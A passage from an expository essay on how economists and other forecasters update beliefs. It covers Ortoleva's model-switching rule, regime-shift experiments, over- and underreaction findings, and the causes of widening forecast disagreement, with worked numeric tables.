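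The 2008 figure alone, with a standard error of 16.8, is too uncertain to settle the matter. If faith was close to zero that year, the first piece of news would have almost entirely replaced the old forecast, but if faith was one standard error higher, the same news would have had a weight of about 2%.

The rise in disagreement and the sudden gain in accuracy are better evidence that something unusual happened, but they have other possible explanations. The only news in the model is the monthly price index, but during the crisis forecasters were also watching oil prices and failing banks. A forecaster who kept her old model and fed this information into it could have become much more accurate within a few months. The gain would look like a change of model to a researcher who was following only consumer prices.

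Giacomini and colleagues also fitted rival theories to the crisis years. In one, forecasters are inattentive and get noisy private readings of the data, but never change models. Its predictions of disagreement were about 22% closer to the survey than those of the preferred model, mainly because it could reproduce the rise in disagreement partway through the crisis. The predictions from Patton and Timmermann's theory, in which forecasters blend the data with fixed long-run beliefs, were about 39% closer. This theory therefore described the crisis better than the preferred model, whose failure had suggested that forecasters gave up their priors, even though it assumes they keep them.

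They also replaced the Bayesian weights with Patton and Timmermann's formula. The weight on news in the crisis then peaked midway through the 18 months instead of at the end, and the fit improved. But that formula uses the gap between the news and the final inflation figure, which nobody knew at the time, so the peak mainly shows when the news was close to that figure. Only the improved fit suggests that forecasters gave the news more weight at that point.

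The published version, *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, is more careful than the working paper. Its abstract says that differing priors and inattention are enough to produce lasting disagreement in normal times, but not during the crisis. Unlike the working paper's abstract, it doesn't mention a loss of faith or a paradigm shift. The stronger reading still appears in the American Economic Association's *Agreeing to disagree* (2020), a summary for general readers. It reports that the researchers took the growing gap between forecasts as a sign that people discard old paradigms in a crisis, but adds that economists don't yet fully understand how crises increase disagreement. The data support only the narrower claim that ordinary updating from fixed priors cannot explain what changed in 2008–09. One possible explanation is that forecasters dropped their old model.

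### A rule for when to switch

For this idea to be useful, it has to specify when people drop a model and what they adopt instead. The working paper by Giacomini and colleagues points to a theory that does both, from Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. It describes someone who has several models in mind, each with a plausibility, but uses only one at a time:

1. She starts with the model she finds most plausible and forecasts as if it were true.
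2. When news arrives, she checks how probable her model had made it.
3. If the probability was above some threshold, she keeps the model and updates by Bayes' rule.
4. If it was at or below the threshold, she goes back to the full list. She uses Bayes' rule to revise the plausibility of every model in the light of the news, and adopts whichever now comes out on top.

With a threshold of zero, she behaves like any other Bayesian, except that she can also update after an event to which she had assigned zero probability. Bayes' rule doesn't cover that case, because it would require dividing by zero.

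Suppose a forecaster has two models of a technology. In the slow model, performance improves by 10 points a year on average, and the chance of a gain of 25 or more in any year is 2%. In the fast model, the average is 30 points and the chance of such a gain is 60%. She considers the slow model 90% plausible and the fast one 10%, so she uses the slow model and predicts a gain of 10 points.

The technology then gains more than 25 points in a year. Her model gave this only a 2% chance, so if her threshold is 5%, she reconsiders. The slow model now scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the fast one 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The fast model is now more than three times as plausible as the slow one, and her forecast rises from 10 to 30. A colleague with a threshold of 1% sees the same news and agrees about both models. She does not reconsider, because 2% is above her threshold, and she still predicts 10.

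If the technology makes another such gain the next year, the slow model's probability for the whole record is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. This is below the colleague's threshold, so she switches too. Someone with a threshold of 0.01% would switch only after a third such year. The table follows all three, along with a standard Bayesian who always averages the two models by plausibility. It assumes that the years are independent, that everyone tests the whole record, and that each model's average stays fixed.

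| Forecast of next year's gain | Before | After 1 large gain | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold of 1% | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold of 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of the first three | 10 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 30 |
| Standard Bayesian | 12 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 30 |

The first three forecasters have the same models, opinions about those models, and evidence, yet their forecasts differ by up to 20 points after the first large gain. The gap closes only when the last of them switches. Disagreement among the Bloomberg forecasters also rose and then fell during the crisis, but other theories can also explain that pattern.

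Each forecaster changed her mind completely in a single year, but their average rises in even steps, as if the whole group were slowly taking in the news. In the first year the average moves by 6.7 points and remains 13.3 points too low if the fast model is true. The information-rigidity test would therefore give a slope of 2 and a weight on news of one third, although no one in the group gave the news that weight. Someone who saw only the consensus would miss the early switch and the refusals to move.

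The same rule can make forecasters overreact or underreact. After the first large gain, the forecaster with the 5% threshold goes above the standard Bayesian's 25.4 because she discards the slow model when it still has a 23% chance of being right. The other two stay far below 25.4. The result also depends on how the test is run. If the colleague with the 1% threshold tested each year separately, she would never switch, because each large gain has a 2% chance under her model.

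Reconsidering does not always lead to a switch, either. Suppose the first forecaster had initially given the slow model 99%. The probability of the large gain under that model would still be below her threshold, so she would return to the list. But the slow model would score 0.0198 against 0.006 for the fast one, so she would choose it again. She switches only if the evidence both makes her doubt the old model and favours a rival she already takes fairly seriously.

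A forecaster could avoid this problem by averaging her models from the start, as the standard Bayesian does. The working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010), gives several reasons why people might use only one. Building and estimating each model takes time, people tend to ignore unlikely possibilities, and many dislike being reminded that they don't know which model is right. Using fewer models may also improve predictions, because a complicated set of theories can fit chance patterns in past data. In Ortoleva's example, an investor uses an economic model that gives a financial crisis a tiny probability. When the crisis comes, she may decide that the model was wrong instead of treating the crisis as bad luck.

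Switching in this way violates the Bayesian standard of consistency, but the violation can be small. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) measures it by Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee her a loss. Someone who almost always follows Bayes' rule and rarely changes models is exposed only to small Dutch books. Switching may also help. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when none of a learner's models is correct, some departures from Bayes' rule can outperform it. Forecasters are often in that position after a discontinuity, because the true pace of change may not be in any model they had considered.

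A leap in someone's forecast doesn't prove that she used a rule like Ortoleva's. The standard Bayesian in the table more than doubled her forecast in one year without discarding her prior. The clearest difference is that someone who averages her models will have put some probability on the fast pace before it arrived. Researchers could detect this in a survey that collects full probability distributions, but with single-number forecasts they would have to distinguish a forecast of 12 from one of 10.

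Surprise alone may not be enough to loosen a prior. In an experiment on events that participants had not foreseen, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that when the new situation kept elements of the old one, people generally gave some probability to the new possibility but left the relative odds of their earlier beliefs unchanged. The results differed when participants had reason to think that the regime might have changed.

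## The view that people misjudge how often the world changes

To judge whether a surprising result means that the regime has changed, a forecaster has to consider how often regimes change and how clearly the evidence distinguishes the new regime from the old. If she reacts to the result but gives too little thought to these conditions, she will hold on to her prior too long in some settings and abandon it too readily in others.

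### How much evidence a shift requires

For a yes-or-no question such as "has the pace changed?", Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if a shift has happened than if it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a shift has happened, or odds of 1 to 19, and sees a result that is four times as likely if it has. Her odds become 4 to 19, so her estimate should rise only to about 17%.

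The answer is low because false alarms are common when shifts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 such situations involve a real shift, a result that appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others will appear 40 times with a shift and 190 times without one. A real shift is therefore present in 40 of the 230 cases where the result appears, or 17%.

A second independent signal of the same strength raises her estimate to 46%, and a third raises it to 77%. The table shows the same calculation for forecasters with different initial views of how common shifts are.

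| Chance of a shift before the evidence | After 1 signal | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

Piccione and Rubinstein note in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognise that two weak positive signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it. If a forecaster judged each result separately, reached 17% both times and averaged the two, she would stay at 17% when she should be at 46%.

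### Experiments on detecting a shift

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people make this kind of judgement. A computer drew balls from one of two urns, a "red" urn with mostly red balls and a "blue" urn with mostly blue ones. Every trial began with the red urn. Before each draw the computer might switch to the blue urn, and it never switched back.

Two numbers described each trial. The transition probability was the chance of a switch before any given draw. The diagnosticity was the likelihood ratio of a single ball, so if the urns were 75% and 25% red, a blue ball was three times likelier to come from the blue urn. Participants knew both numbers, which stayed on the screen throughout. They therefore had everything they needed to work out the correct answer:

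odds of a switch now = (previous odds + q) ÷ (1 − q) × likelihood ratio of the latest ball

If the transition probability q is 5% and the diagnosticity is 4, then after three blue balls in a row the probability that a switch has happened is 83%. This is higher than the 77% in the table because each draw brings another chance of a switch.

Massey and Wu expected participants to respond mainly to the balls and too little to the two numbers behind them. They called this system neglect. The idea came from work by the psychologists Griffin and Tversky on how people judge samples. If a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails, only the surplus of heads over tails matters in judging which. So 32 heads in 60 flips (a surplus of 4) is better evidence of a bias towards heads than 4 heads in 5 flips (a surplus of 3), but people find the 4 in 5 more convincing.

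If people react to signals of change in much the same way everywhere, they will react too little in unstable settings with precise signals, where a large response is warranted, and too much in stable settings with noisy signals. The prediction is relative, so it would hold even if people under-reacted everywhere, provided they did so most in unstable settings with precise signals.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago judged the probability of a switch after each of ten balls, in 18 trials. Massey and Wu combined four transition probabilities (2%, 5%, 10% and 20%) with three diagnosticities (1.5, 3 and 9). Participants under-reacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. The shortfall was largest in the most unstable and precise condition (20% and 9), where participants typically revised their estimates by 11.6 percentage points when the correct revision was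 23.1. In the most stable and noisy condition (2% and 1.5), they typically revised by 2.2 points when the correct revision was 5.6.

Those raw revisions support the hypothesis less well than they seem to. Participants made about 50% of the correct revision in the unstable, precise condition and only 39% in the stable, noisy one, the opposite of the predicted order. Better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to the judgements. Its estimates imply that participants treated transition probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% roughly as if they were 3%, 6%, 7% and 10%, and diagnosticities of 1.5, 3 and 9 as if they were about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.6. So they knew which settings were more changeable and which signals were clearer, but they greatly underestimated the differences.

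Random error could produce some of this pattern, since a careless answer can only be too low when the correct one is near 100%. In the second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences for which the correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the correct answer was 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy setting, and almost exactly the same after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, precise setting. Participants gave too much weight to sequences that suggested a change and too little to settings that did, and 29 of the 32 fitted the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

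In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning nine cents per correct answer. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, mostly in the stable, noisy conditions. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch averaged only 11%, which is too low for a perfect predictor to have predicted blue. In the most unstable and precise condition, the average was 90%. Perfect predictors would also have shown part of that gap, because a single blue ball in the unstable, precise condition raises the correct probability from below a quarter to about three quarters, so even they would have first predicted blue at well above 50%.

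### Forecasting a drifting series

The urns allow only one change, from one known state to another. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, studied a setting closer to business forecasting, where people predicted demand from its past values. Some shocks to demand lasted for one period and others were permanent. The best forecast moves part of the way towards the latest figure, by this fraction of the last error:

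weight on the latest error = 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

W is the squared size of the permanent shocks divided by the squared size of the temporary ones. This is the long-run weight that the Kalman filter gives to news.

When there were no permanent shocks, the correct weight was 0 and participants used 0.39. When permanent shocks were four times the size of temporary ones, the correct weight was 0.94 and they used 0.70. They therefore overreacted in the stable series and underreacted in the unstable one, and overreacting reduced their accuracy more.

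The result held up well when Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated these two conditions with 274 students at two American universities, in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*. The weights were 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable series and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one. All were somewhat closer to the correct values than in the original, but still too high in the stable series and too low in the unstable one. Because the correct weights are so near 0 and 1, however, careless answers would mostly err in these same directions, so carelessness may account for some of the gap. Massey and Wu's second experiment guards better against that explanation.

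### Weak signals and strong signals

The clarity of a signal affects how people react to it even when the world cannot change. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people usually know which direction news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. Because they know this, they adjust their estimate of the news's strength towards a moderate level, so weak news seems stronger than it is and strong news seems weaker.

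They tested this with 500 people online, who saw a card from one of two decks and judged which deck it came from. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the answers fitted this curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Participants treated a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, a ratio of 4 as about 3.1 and a ratio of 20 as only 7.6. A forecaster with a 5% prior who made the same error would move to 29% after evidence with a ratio of 20, when she should move to 51%. This example extrapolates to a rarer event than the experiments covered, since their priors ran from 25% to 50%.

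Basketball fans made similar mistakes when they estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. They gave first-quarter shots, which are weak predictors of the result, about 1.6 times the proper weight, and gave last-quarter shots less than two thirds of the proper weight.

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in markets, where nobody knows the correct probabilities. Their test assumes that a person who updates correctly should, on average, change her mind only as much as she learns. Someone whose estimate goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50% has moved without learning anything. In about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks, when news was far more informative about the outcome, they moved by the right amount or too little. Bets on about 260,000 sporting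 events showed the same broad pattern. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they measure belief less directly than answers in a laboratory do.

### How individuals overreact while the consensus lags

Whether professional economists overreact or underreact depends on whether their forecasts are studied individually or as a consensus. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the information-rigidity test on 22 forecast series, for the consensus and individual forecasters. The consensus underreacted in 17 of the 22, while individuals overreacted in 14. The exceptions included unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals underreacted too.

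The two findings are compatible when forecasters have different information. Suppose growth next year is equally likely to be 4% or 0%, and a hundred forecasters all start with a forecast of 2%. Each then gets a private tip that is right 60% of the time. Forecasters told to expect 4% should forecast 0.6 × 4 = 2.4%, and those told to expect 0% should forecast 1.6%. But these forecasters overreact, and forecast 3% or 1% instead.

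If growth is going to be 4%, sixty forecasters get a good tip and predict 3%, while forty get a bad one and predict 1%. The consensus is therefore 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2%, which is up 0.2 points but still 1.8 points too low. Over many years, growth after a good tip averages 2.4%, so a forecaster who predicts 3% each time overshoots by an average of 0.6 points. If everyone had updated correctly, the consensus would have reached only 2.08%. Overreaction thus makes individual forecasts less accurate over many years, but here it moves the consensus slightly closer to actual growth.

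A mistake in recording a forecast would also look like overreaction, because it inflates the revision and shifts the error the other way. Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction when they compared revisions at one horizon with errors at another. They attribute this overreaction to forecasters exaggerating the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. They estimate that on average forecasters respond about 50% more strongly than they should.

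Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, give a different explanation, which bears more directly on priors. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters prints the latest official figures on its questionnaire. Adam, Kuang and Xie compared those figures with each forecaster's earlier predictions to split her revisions into a response to public news, a response to her prior and a remainder, which they treat as mostly private information. Forecasters stayed too close to their priors for every variable at every horizon. They also overreacted to the remainder in almost every case and usually under-reacted to the public news.

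Overconfidence can produce all of this. Suppose an economist thinks tips from her business contacts are more reliable than they are. She gives each new tip too much weight. By the next survey, the old tips have become part of her prior, so she overrates that as well. When official figures arrive, she gives them too little weight because she trusts both her prior and her new tips too much. Adam and colleagues estimate that forecasters understate the typical error in their private information by a factor of two to five. In line with this account, forecasts would have been more accurate if each person had replaced her own private information with the panel's average.

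So a forecaster can lean too heavily on her prior and overreact to news at the same time, if the news is her own.

### From students to professionals

Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, summarise the evidence as mostly overreaction in surveys of forecasters and mostly under-reaction in experiments where people judge which state they are in. This difference may depend as much on what people are asked as on who they are. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants given the same information under-reacted when judging the underlying state but overreacted when revising forecasts. Massey and Wu's participants also under-reacted when they gave probabilities and overreacted when they predicted the next ball. An expert might therefore be too slow to say that the pace of a technology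 has changed, yet too quick to raise her forecast for next year.

A larger difference is that Massey and Wu told participants how likely a switch was, so any failure to use that number was a mistake. A professional has to estimate it. If she barely reacts to a surprising result, she may be neglecting how unstable her field is, or she may have considered this and decided that shifts happen 1% of the time. In the table above, an expert who starts at 1% and one who starts at 20% are 46 points apart after one signal. Researchers can call one of them biased only if they know how often shifts happen.

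Having to find the odds for themselves seems unlikely to make professionals do better than students. The students neglected numbers that were in front of them, and practice helped only a little, with no improvement after the first few trials. They also learned after each trial whether and when the urn had switched, while someone forecasting a technology may wait years to find out. Professionals often have a stake in the answer too. Massey and Wu suggest that a traditional retailer would be slower to accept that shopping had moved online than a company that stood to gain from it.

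Survey data give some indirect support. Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters overreacted less when a series was more persistent, meaning that changes in it tended to last. People who paid too little attention to persistence would behave this way, but the model Bordalo and colleagues prefer also predicts it. Interest rates are a more concrete case. They fell for decades, and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend, so their one-year-ahead forecasts of the ten-year US government bond rate were too high by almost half a percentage point on average. Yet individual forecasters tended to overreact to quarterly news about the same rate, which means they responded too strongly to temporary movements while underreacting to the lasting decline.

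Real settings also have many more features than an experiment with two urns, and the simple pattern may not hold in them. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which neglecting one feature of a setting makes people overreact to weak signals and under-react to strong ones, while neglecting several can break that pattern. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction when the setting is complex and the signals are noisy. The laboratory results are therefore more useful for warning that people adjust too little to their setting than for predicting whether a given expert will overreact or under-react.

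### Where a technological discontinuity belongs

A discontinuity seems at first to belong with the stable, noisy settings, because lasting breaks in a technology's trend are rare in most fields and one impressive result may owe a lot to luck or to a flattering test. If so, we would expect people to tend to overreact to signs of a break. For example, in the late 1980s an American company moved resources into X-ray-based chipmaking after it saw Japanese manufacturers do so, but the expected shift to that method never came.

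It is easy to argue the opposite about a field that has already changed pace more than once and where several independent measures jump together. Such a setting is unstable and its signals are precise, so system neglect would make people react too little. Schwinn, the leading American bicycle maker, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its dominance. It is much easier to see in hindsight which kind of setting each company was in.

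The historical record does not settle how common shifts are, because the count depends on the expected trend. The eleven discontinuities that AI Impacts found in warship size average about one every 22 years, or 5% a year, but none of them counts as a discontinuity if the expected growth was hyperbolic. The precision of the signal is equally open to dispute, because a new test score may measure performance on that test exactly but be a very noisy measure of what the technology can do elsewhere.

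The hypothesis is even harder to apply when shifts are rare but the signal is very clear. Neglecting how rare shifts are makes people react too much, while neglecting how clear the signal is makes them react too little, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which effect will be larger. The experimenters also told participants what the new regime would look like. Nobody knows this after a real discontinuity, which is also a problem for Ortoleva's switching rule.

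The most defensible reading for AI is that the setting forecasters face changes as evidence accumulates. The first large jump in a single measure is a noisy signal in a field that had seemed stable, so caution is reasonable. After several jumps on unrelated measures, change looks more frequent and the evidence clearer, and forecasters who keep reacting as they did to the first jump will fall behind. Errors in AI forecasts since 2022 can test this only if researchers classify the setting before looking at the errors. Otherwise, they could call the setting unstable whenever forecasters under-reacted and stable whenever they overreacted.

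## What widening disagreement does and does not show

Patton and Timmermann interpret the wider spread of forecasts in recessions as a sign that forecasters rely more on their priors. The updating rule is consistent with that explanation and with three others. In one of them, forecasts move far apart even though no forecaster changes how much she relies on her prior.

### Four ways for forecasts to move apart

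Take two forecasters who each combine a prior, p, with their own reading of the latest evidence, r, using a weight on the prior, w. A bar over a letter means the average for the two. The gap between their forecasts is then exactly:

f₁ − f₂ = w̄ × (p₁ − p₂) + (1 − w̄) × (r₁ − r₂) + (w₂ − w₁) × (r̄ − p̄)

The gap can widen because both forecasters put more weight on unequal priors, because their priors drift apart, or because they read the same evidence differently. It can also widen because the surprise, r̄ − p̄, is larger and their weights are unequal. (The weights might become more unequal too, but that is not a general move towards priors.)

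Suppose the two forecasters have priors of 8 and 12 points for a technology's yearly improvement, and both read the latest evidence as showing 10 points. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Priors | Weight on prior | Readings | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 and 12 | 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 9 and 11 |
| Both rely more on their priors | 8 and 12 | 0.8 | 10 and 10 | 8.4 and 11.6 |
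| Their priors drift apart | 6.8 and 13.2 | 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 8.4 and 11.6 |
| They read the evidence differently | 8 and 12 | 0.5 | 8.8 and 11.2 | 8.4 and 11.6 |

The last three rows end in the same pair of forecasts, so someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell which change had happened.

### A bigger surprise

Now suppose the two forecasters share a prior of 10 and interpret every signal the same way, but one gives the prior a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.4.

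| Signal | Forecast with weight 0.8 | Forecast with weight 0.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 14 | 22 | 8 |

The forecasters disagree ten times as much after the signal of 30 because the surprise is ten times as large. Neither has changed the weight they put on their prior, and neither is necessarily making a mistake. If both priors have a standard deviation of 2, a weight of 0.8 on the prior is right for someone who thinks the measurement has a typical error of 4, and 0.4 is right for someone who thinks the error is about 1.6. In ordinary times, when surprises are small, this disagreement about the measurement error makes little difference to their forecasts.

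The consensus moves 40% of the way to the signal in both cases, from 10 to 10.8 and from 10 to 18. If the panel had started to rely more on its priors, that share would have fallen. Patton and Timmermann's model could not capture this effect, because they gave every forecaster the same κ to keep the model tractable. The combination of bigger surprises and unequal weights might therefore have looked like a shift towards priors in their results.

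Some evidence suggests that weights differ across forecasters. *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?* (Manzan, 2021) describes earlier work that estimated weights from single-number forecasts, treating the latest official figure as the signal. The weights differed significantly across forecasters at most horizons. Giacomini and colleagues could match the Bloomberg survey in normal years by giving everyone who updated the same weights. But a forecaster who leaves her forecast unchanged for a month in effect gives her old figure a weight of 1, and at least half the panel did so in a typical month.

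The newest evidence is Ahn and Farmer's *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* (2025). They split the inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters into long-term beliefs, private information and public news, and let the response to public news vary by forecaster. In normal times, long-term beliefs explain most of the disagreement about the distant future, and private information explains most of it about the near future. In downturns and periods of high uncertainty, differing responses to public news become the largest source of disagreement at every horizon. In their model, these responses differ because forecasters disagree about how much of a change in inflation will last.

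This helps with inflation, where disagreement rises in bad times but Patton and Timmermann found no significant shift towards priors. It does not fully isolate the effect of bigger surprises, since Ahn and Farmer say forecasters may also be interpreting public news differently or paying more attention to it. They also found that the Federal Reserve's response to news reduces disagreement about public information but not disagreement from private information or long-term beliefs, so the source of the disagreement matters in practice.

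### Why more data may not bring agreement

Different readings of the same evidence may not converge, even as the evidence accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues show why with an example in which there are two possible states of the world and two people see the same endless series of signals.

Suppose Anna and Beth want to know whether a technology's pace has changed, and their signals are test results, each either strong or weak. Anna expects 70% of results to be strong if the pace has changed and 30% if it hasn't. Beth expects 75% and 25%. Both are almost sure of their figures, but each allows a small chance that the tests are uninformative and could produce any proportion of strong results.

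After many thousands of tests, 70% of the results are strong. Anna expected 70% if the pace had changed, so she becomes nearly certain that it has. Beth expected 75%, and chance cannot explain the shortfall over so many tests, so she concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to her prior. If Anna started at 33% and Beth at 67%, Anna is now close to 100% and Beth is still at 67%. They end up at least 33 percentage points apart whatever proportion of the results is strong. This holds even if their expected figures are much closer than 70% and 75%, as long as each is confident enough in her own.

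In the standard theory, forecasters would agree, because each would attribute any mismatch between the evidence and their expectations to chance, however large the sample. Acemoglu and colleagues find that implausible. An inspector might take traces of radioactivity at three sites as proof of a secret weapons programme, but if she found the same traces at every site in the country, she would suspect the instruments. A surprising test result can similarly divide experts if some see a breakthrough and others see a faulty test.

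This permanent disagreement doesn't always occur. If people's doubts about the signals follow a distribution with thin tails, such as the bell curve, small doubts leave only small disagreements. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, beliefs first come close together and stay close for a long time before they diverge, so a period of convergence doesn't guarantee lasting agreement. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) finds that when people are unsure how biased a public source is, more exposure to it can drive their opinions further apart and further from the truth.

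### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate some of these causes by asking for forecasts at several horizons. In Patton and Timmermann's simulations, disagreement grows mostly at long horizons when forecasters' priors move further apart, and mostly at short horizons when forecasters give more weight to their existing priors. Long-range forecasts already depend almost entirely on priors, so the extra weight changes them little.

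The table illustrates this with their formula and estimates for growth. It gives the standard deviation across forecasters, assuming that data-based forecasts typically miss by 1.5 percentage points at long range and 0.3 at short range.

| | Long range | Short range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Priors 30% further apart | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| More weight on priors (κ² halved) | 0.36 | 0.14 |

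In their survey, forecasters disagreed significantly more about growth when expected growth was weak, but only at horizons of 15 months or less. This pattern is more consistent with forecasters relying heavily on their priors in weak periods than with those priors diverging. However, the consensus forecast two years ahead barely changes from year to year, so a correlation between expected growth and disagreement would be hard to detect at that horizon. Disagreement at short horizons can also widen because forecasters interpret news differently or face bigger surprises.

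The method works best when news soon loses its relevance. *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2009) found that in the G7 countries, growth forecasts contain little information beyond six quarters, while inflation forecasts have some predictive value beyond 24 months, and in some countries beyond 36. Two people who interpret the same inflation news differently may therefore still disagree about inflation two years ahead. A lasting jump in a technology stays relevant, so long-range disagreement about it could come from different interpretations of the news as easily as from different priors.

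Individual revisions give a more direct test. In the example with a prior of 10 and a signal of 30, a forecaster whose usual weight on the prior is 0.8 should move by 4 points. If she moves by only 2, her weight has risen to 0.9. If every forecaster moves by her usual share of the gap between prior and signal, the bigger surprise explains the wider spread. If some forecasters revise up and others down after the same announcement, they probably read it differently. The test requires a matched panel, in which the same people answer the same question at two dates. It also requires knowing what news each person saw, which is difficult in a crisis because there is so much of it.

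### Measuring the weight directly

Manzan avoided that last problem by using density forecasts, in which people assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes. Under the simple updating rule, the precision of the revised forecast equals the precision of the prior plus the precision of the signal. The weight on the prior is therefore:

w = precision of last quarter's forecast ÷ precision of this quarter's forecast

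We can calculate how much weight a forecaster puts on her prior without knowing what she read between two surveys. If the standard deviation of her growth forecast falls from 1 point to 0.8, her precision (1 divided by the variance) rises from 1 to about 1.56, so her weight on the prior is 1 ÷ 1.56, or 0.64.

Manzan applied this to current-year forecasts of growth and inflation from 32 members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1992 and 2013, and to a similar European panel. Since forecasters know more as the year goes on, the ratio should never exceed 1. It quite often did, because forecasters became less certain as the end of the year approached.

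One such case followed a report in October 2003 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, its fastest since 1984. Of the 20 forecasters who answered both before and after the report, 13 gave a wider distribution afterwards.

The survey's design accounts for part of this. Four of the 20 had put all their probability on growth of 2% to 3%. If one of them moved her whole range up by half a point, to between 2.5% and 3.5%, she would have to split her probability between two boxes and would look less certain than before. A worse distortion affected the European survey in early 2009, when the lowest box on the form was "below −1%" and forecasters put about 70% of their probability there. The next form went down to −6%, so uncertainty seemed to jump. Manzan corrected for this by rebuilding the cut-off distributions around each person's single-number forecast.

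Many ratios above 1 remained after that correction, even among forecasters who had used three or more boxes. Across each panel as a whole, surprises in either direction tended to raise the ratio, although for US growth only good surprises clearly did. Some carelessness was likely, but carelessness alone would not link the ratio to surprises. In a separate survey, 17 forecasters said they produced density forecasts only because the survey asked for them.

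Manzan also ran a formal test, which rejected the Bayesian model for 45% of forecasters on US growth, 62% on US inflation, and about three quarters of the European panel. These rates overstate how many forecasters depart from the model, because the test assumes that precision is, on average, the same in the fourth quarter as in the third. A Bayesian forecaster who learned a lot from the year's final data would therefore fail it.

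The ratios are better evidence, but they count only against the bell-curve version of Bayes' rule. The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 99% chance to a pace of 10 points a year and a 1% chance to a pace of 30. After a reading of 25, she would be about 60% sure that the pace had changed. The standard deviation of her forecast would rise from 2.8 to about 8, giving a ratio of roughly 8, even though she had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

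A high ratio after a shock is therefore ambiguous. If it is still below 1, it could mean that a forecaster is relying more on her prior, but a ratio above 1 suggests that the news has made her doubt her earlier view, as in Ortoleva's theory of changing models. Overall, Manzan finds that professionals mostly update as the simple rule requires, and that when they don't, it is mainly because they were too confident early in the year.

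### Growth, inflation and disasters

The studies of economic crises conflict less than they seem to, partly because they examined different variables. The shift towards priors that Patton and Timmermann reported was for growth, while the loss of faith that Giacomini and colleagues reported was for inflation.

Forecasters also have better data during the year on inflation than on growth. By late June they have five monthly price figures, each of which feeds into the annual rate they are forecasting, but official growth figures for only one quarter. If a slump also makes growth data noisier, they have good reason to fall back on their priors more for growth than for inflation. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

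Natural disasters mainly affect how much attention forecasters pay to the news. Inattentive forecasters put a weight of 1 on their old figures. When they start reading the news, that weight falls, so weights across the panel become more equal. The faster consensus after a disaster therefore doesn't show that any forecaster has lost confidence in her model. In 2008–09, by contrast, the Bloomberg panel's forecasts changed without any rise in attention.

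Dovern and colleagues found that forecasters across the G7 disagreed more during recessions. Any of the four causes could have produced this, so the finding doesn't show whether forecasters give their priors more weight in bad times.

### When a panel agrees and is wrong

Disagreement is also only part of a panel's uncertainty. If we combine everyone's probability distributions into one, giving each person equal weight, then:

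total variance = average variance of individual distributions + variance of forecasts across people

The last term is disagreement. If two people forecast 14 and 22, each with a standard deviation of 2, the total variance is 4 + 16 = 20. If both forecast 18 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, the total variance is again 20, but the disagreement term is zero.

The two parts can move in opposite directions. After the surprising growth report of 2003, most individual distributions widened, but the standard deviation of the combined US distribution fell from 0.80 to 0.68 points, probably because the central forecasts had moved closer together.

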